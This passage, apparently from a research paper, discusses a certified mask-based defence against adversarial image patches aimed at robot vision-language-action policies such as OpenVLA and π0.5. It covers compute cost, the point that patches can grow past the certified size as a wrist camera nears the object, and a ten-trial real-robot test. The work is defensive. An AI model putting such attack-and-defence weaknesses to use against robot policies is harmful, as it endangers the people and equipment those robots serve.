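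*Patch size and running time.* With $K$ masks, a single decision can take up to $K+K^2$ runs of the policy. On an image 224 pixels wide, protecting against 38-pixel patches takes 25 masks, each 75 pixels wide, and up to 650 runs. Most attacks on OpenVLA use 50-pixel patches, which would take 49 masks of the same size and up to 2,450 runs. At the 265 milliseconds per run that Zhu and colleagues measured for OpenVLA, 650 consecutive runs would take almost three minutes. If the first mask passes all its checks, 26 runs are enough, but they still take about seven seconds. Running several at once would shorten this, and policies such as π0 need fewer decisions because they decide on many movements at a time.

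Protecting against larger patches also lowered success and certification rates in the tests. The limit applies to the patch's size in the image, not its physical size, so a patch can exceed it as a wrist camera approaches, just when the gripper is about to close.

On a real Piper robot, π0.5 completed a pick-and-place task in 9 of 10 trials without a patch and 4 of 10 with one. With the defence it completed 6 of 10, and 3 of those were certified throughout. With so few trials, the two extra successes could easily be due to chance.
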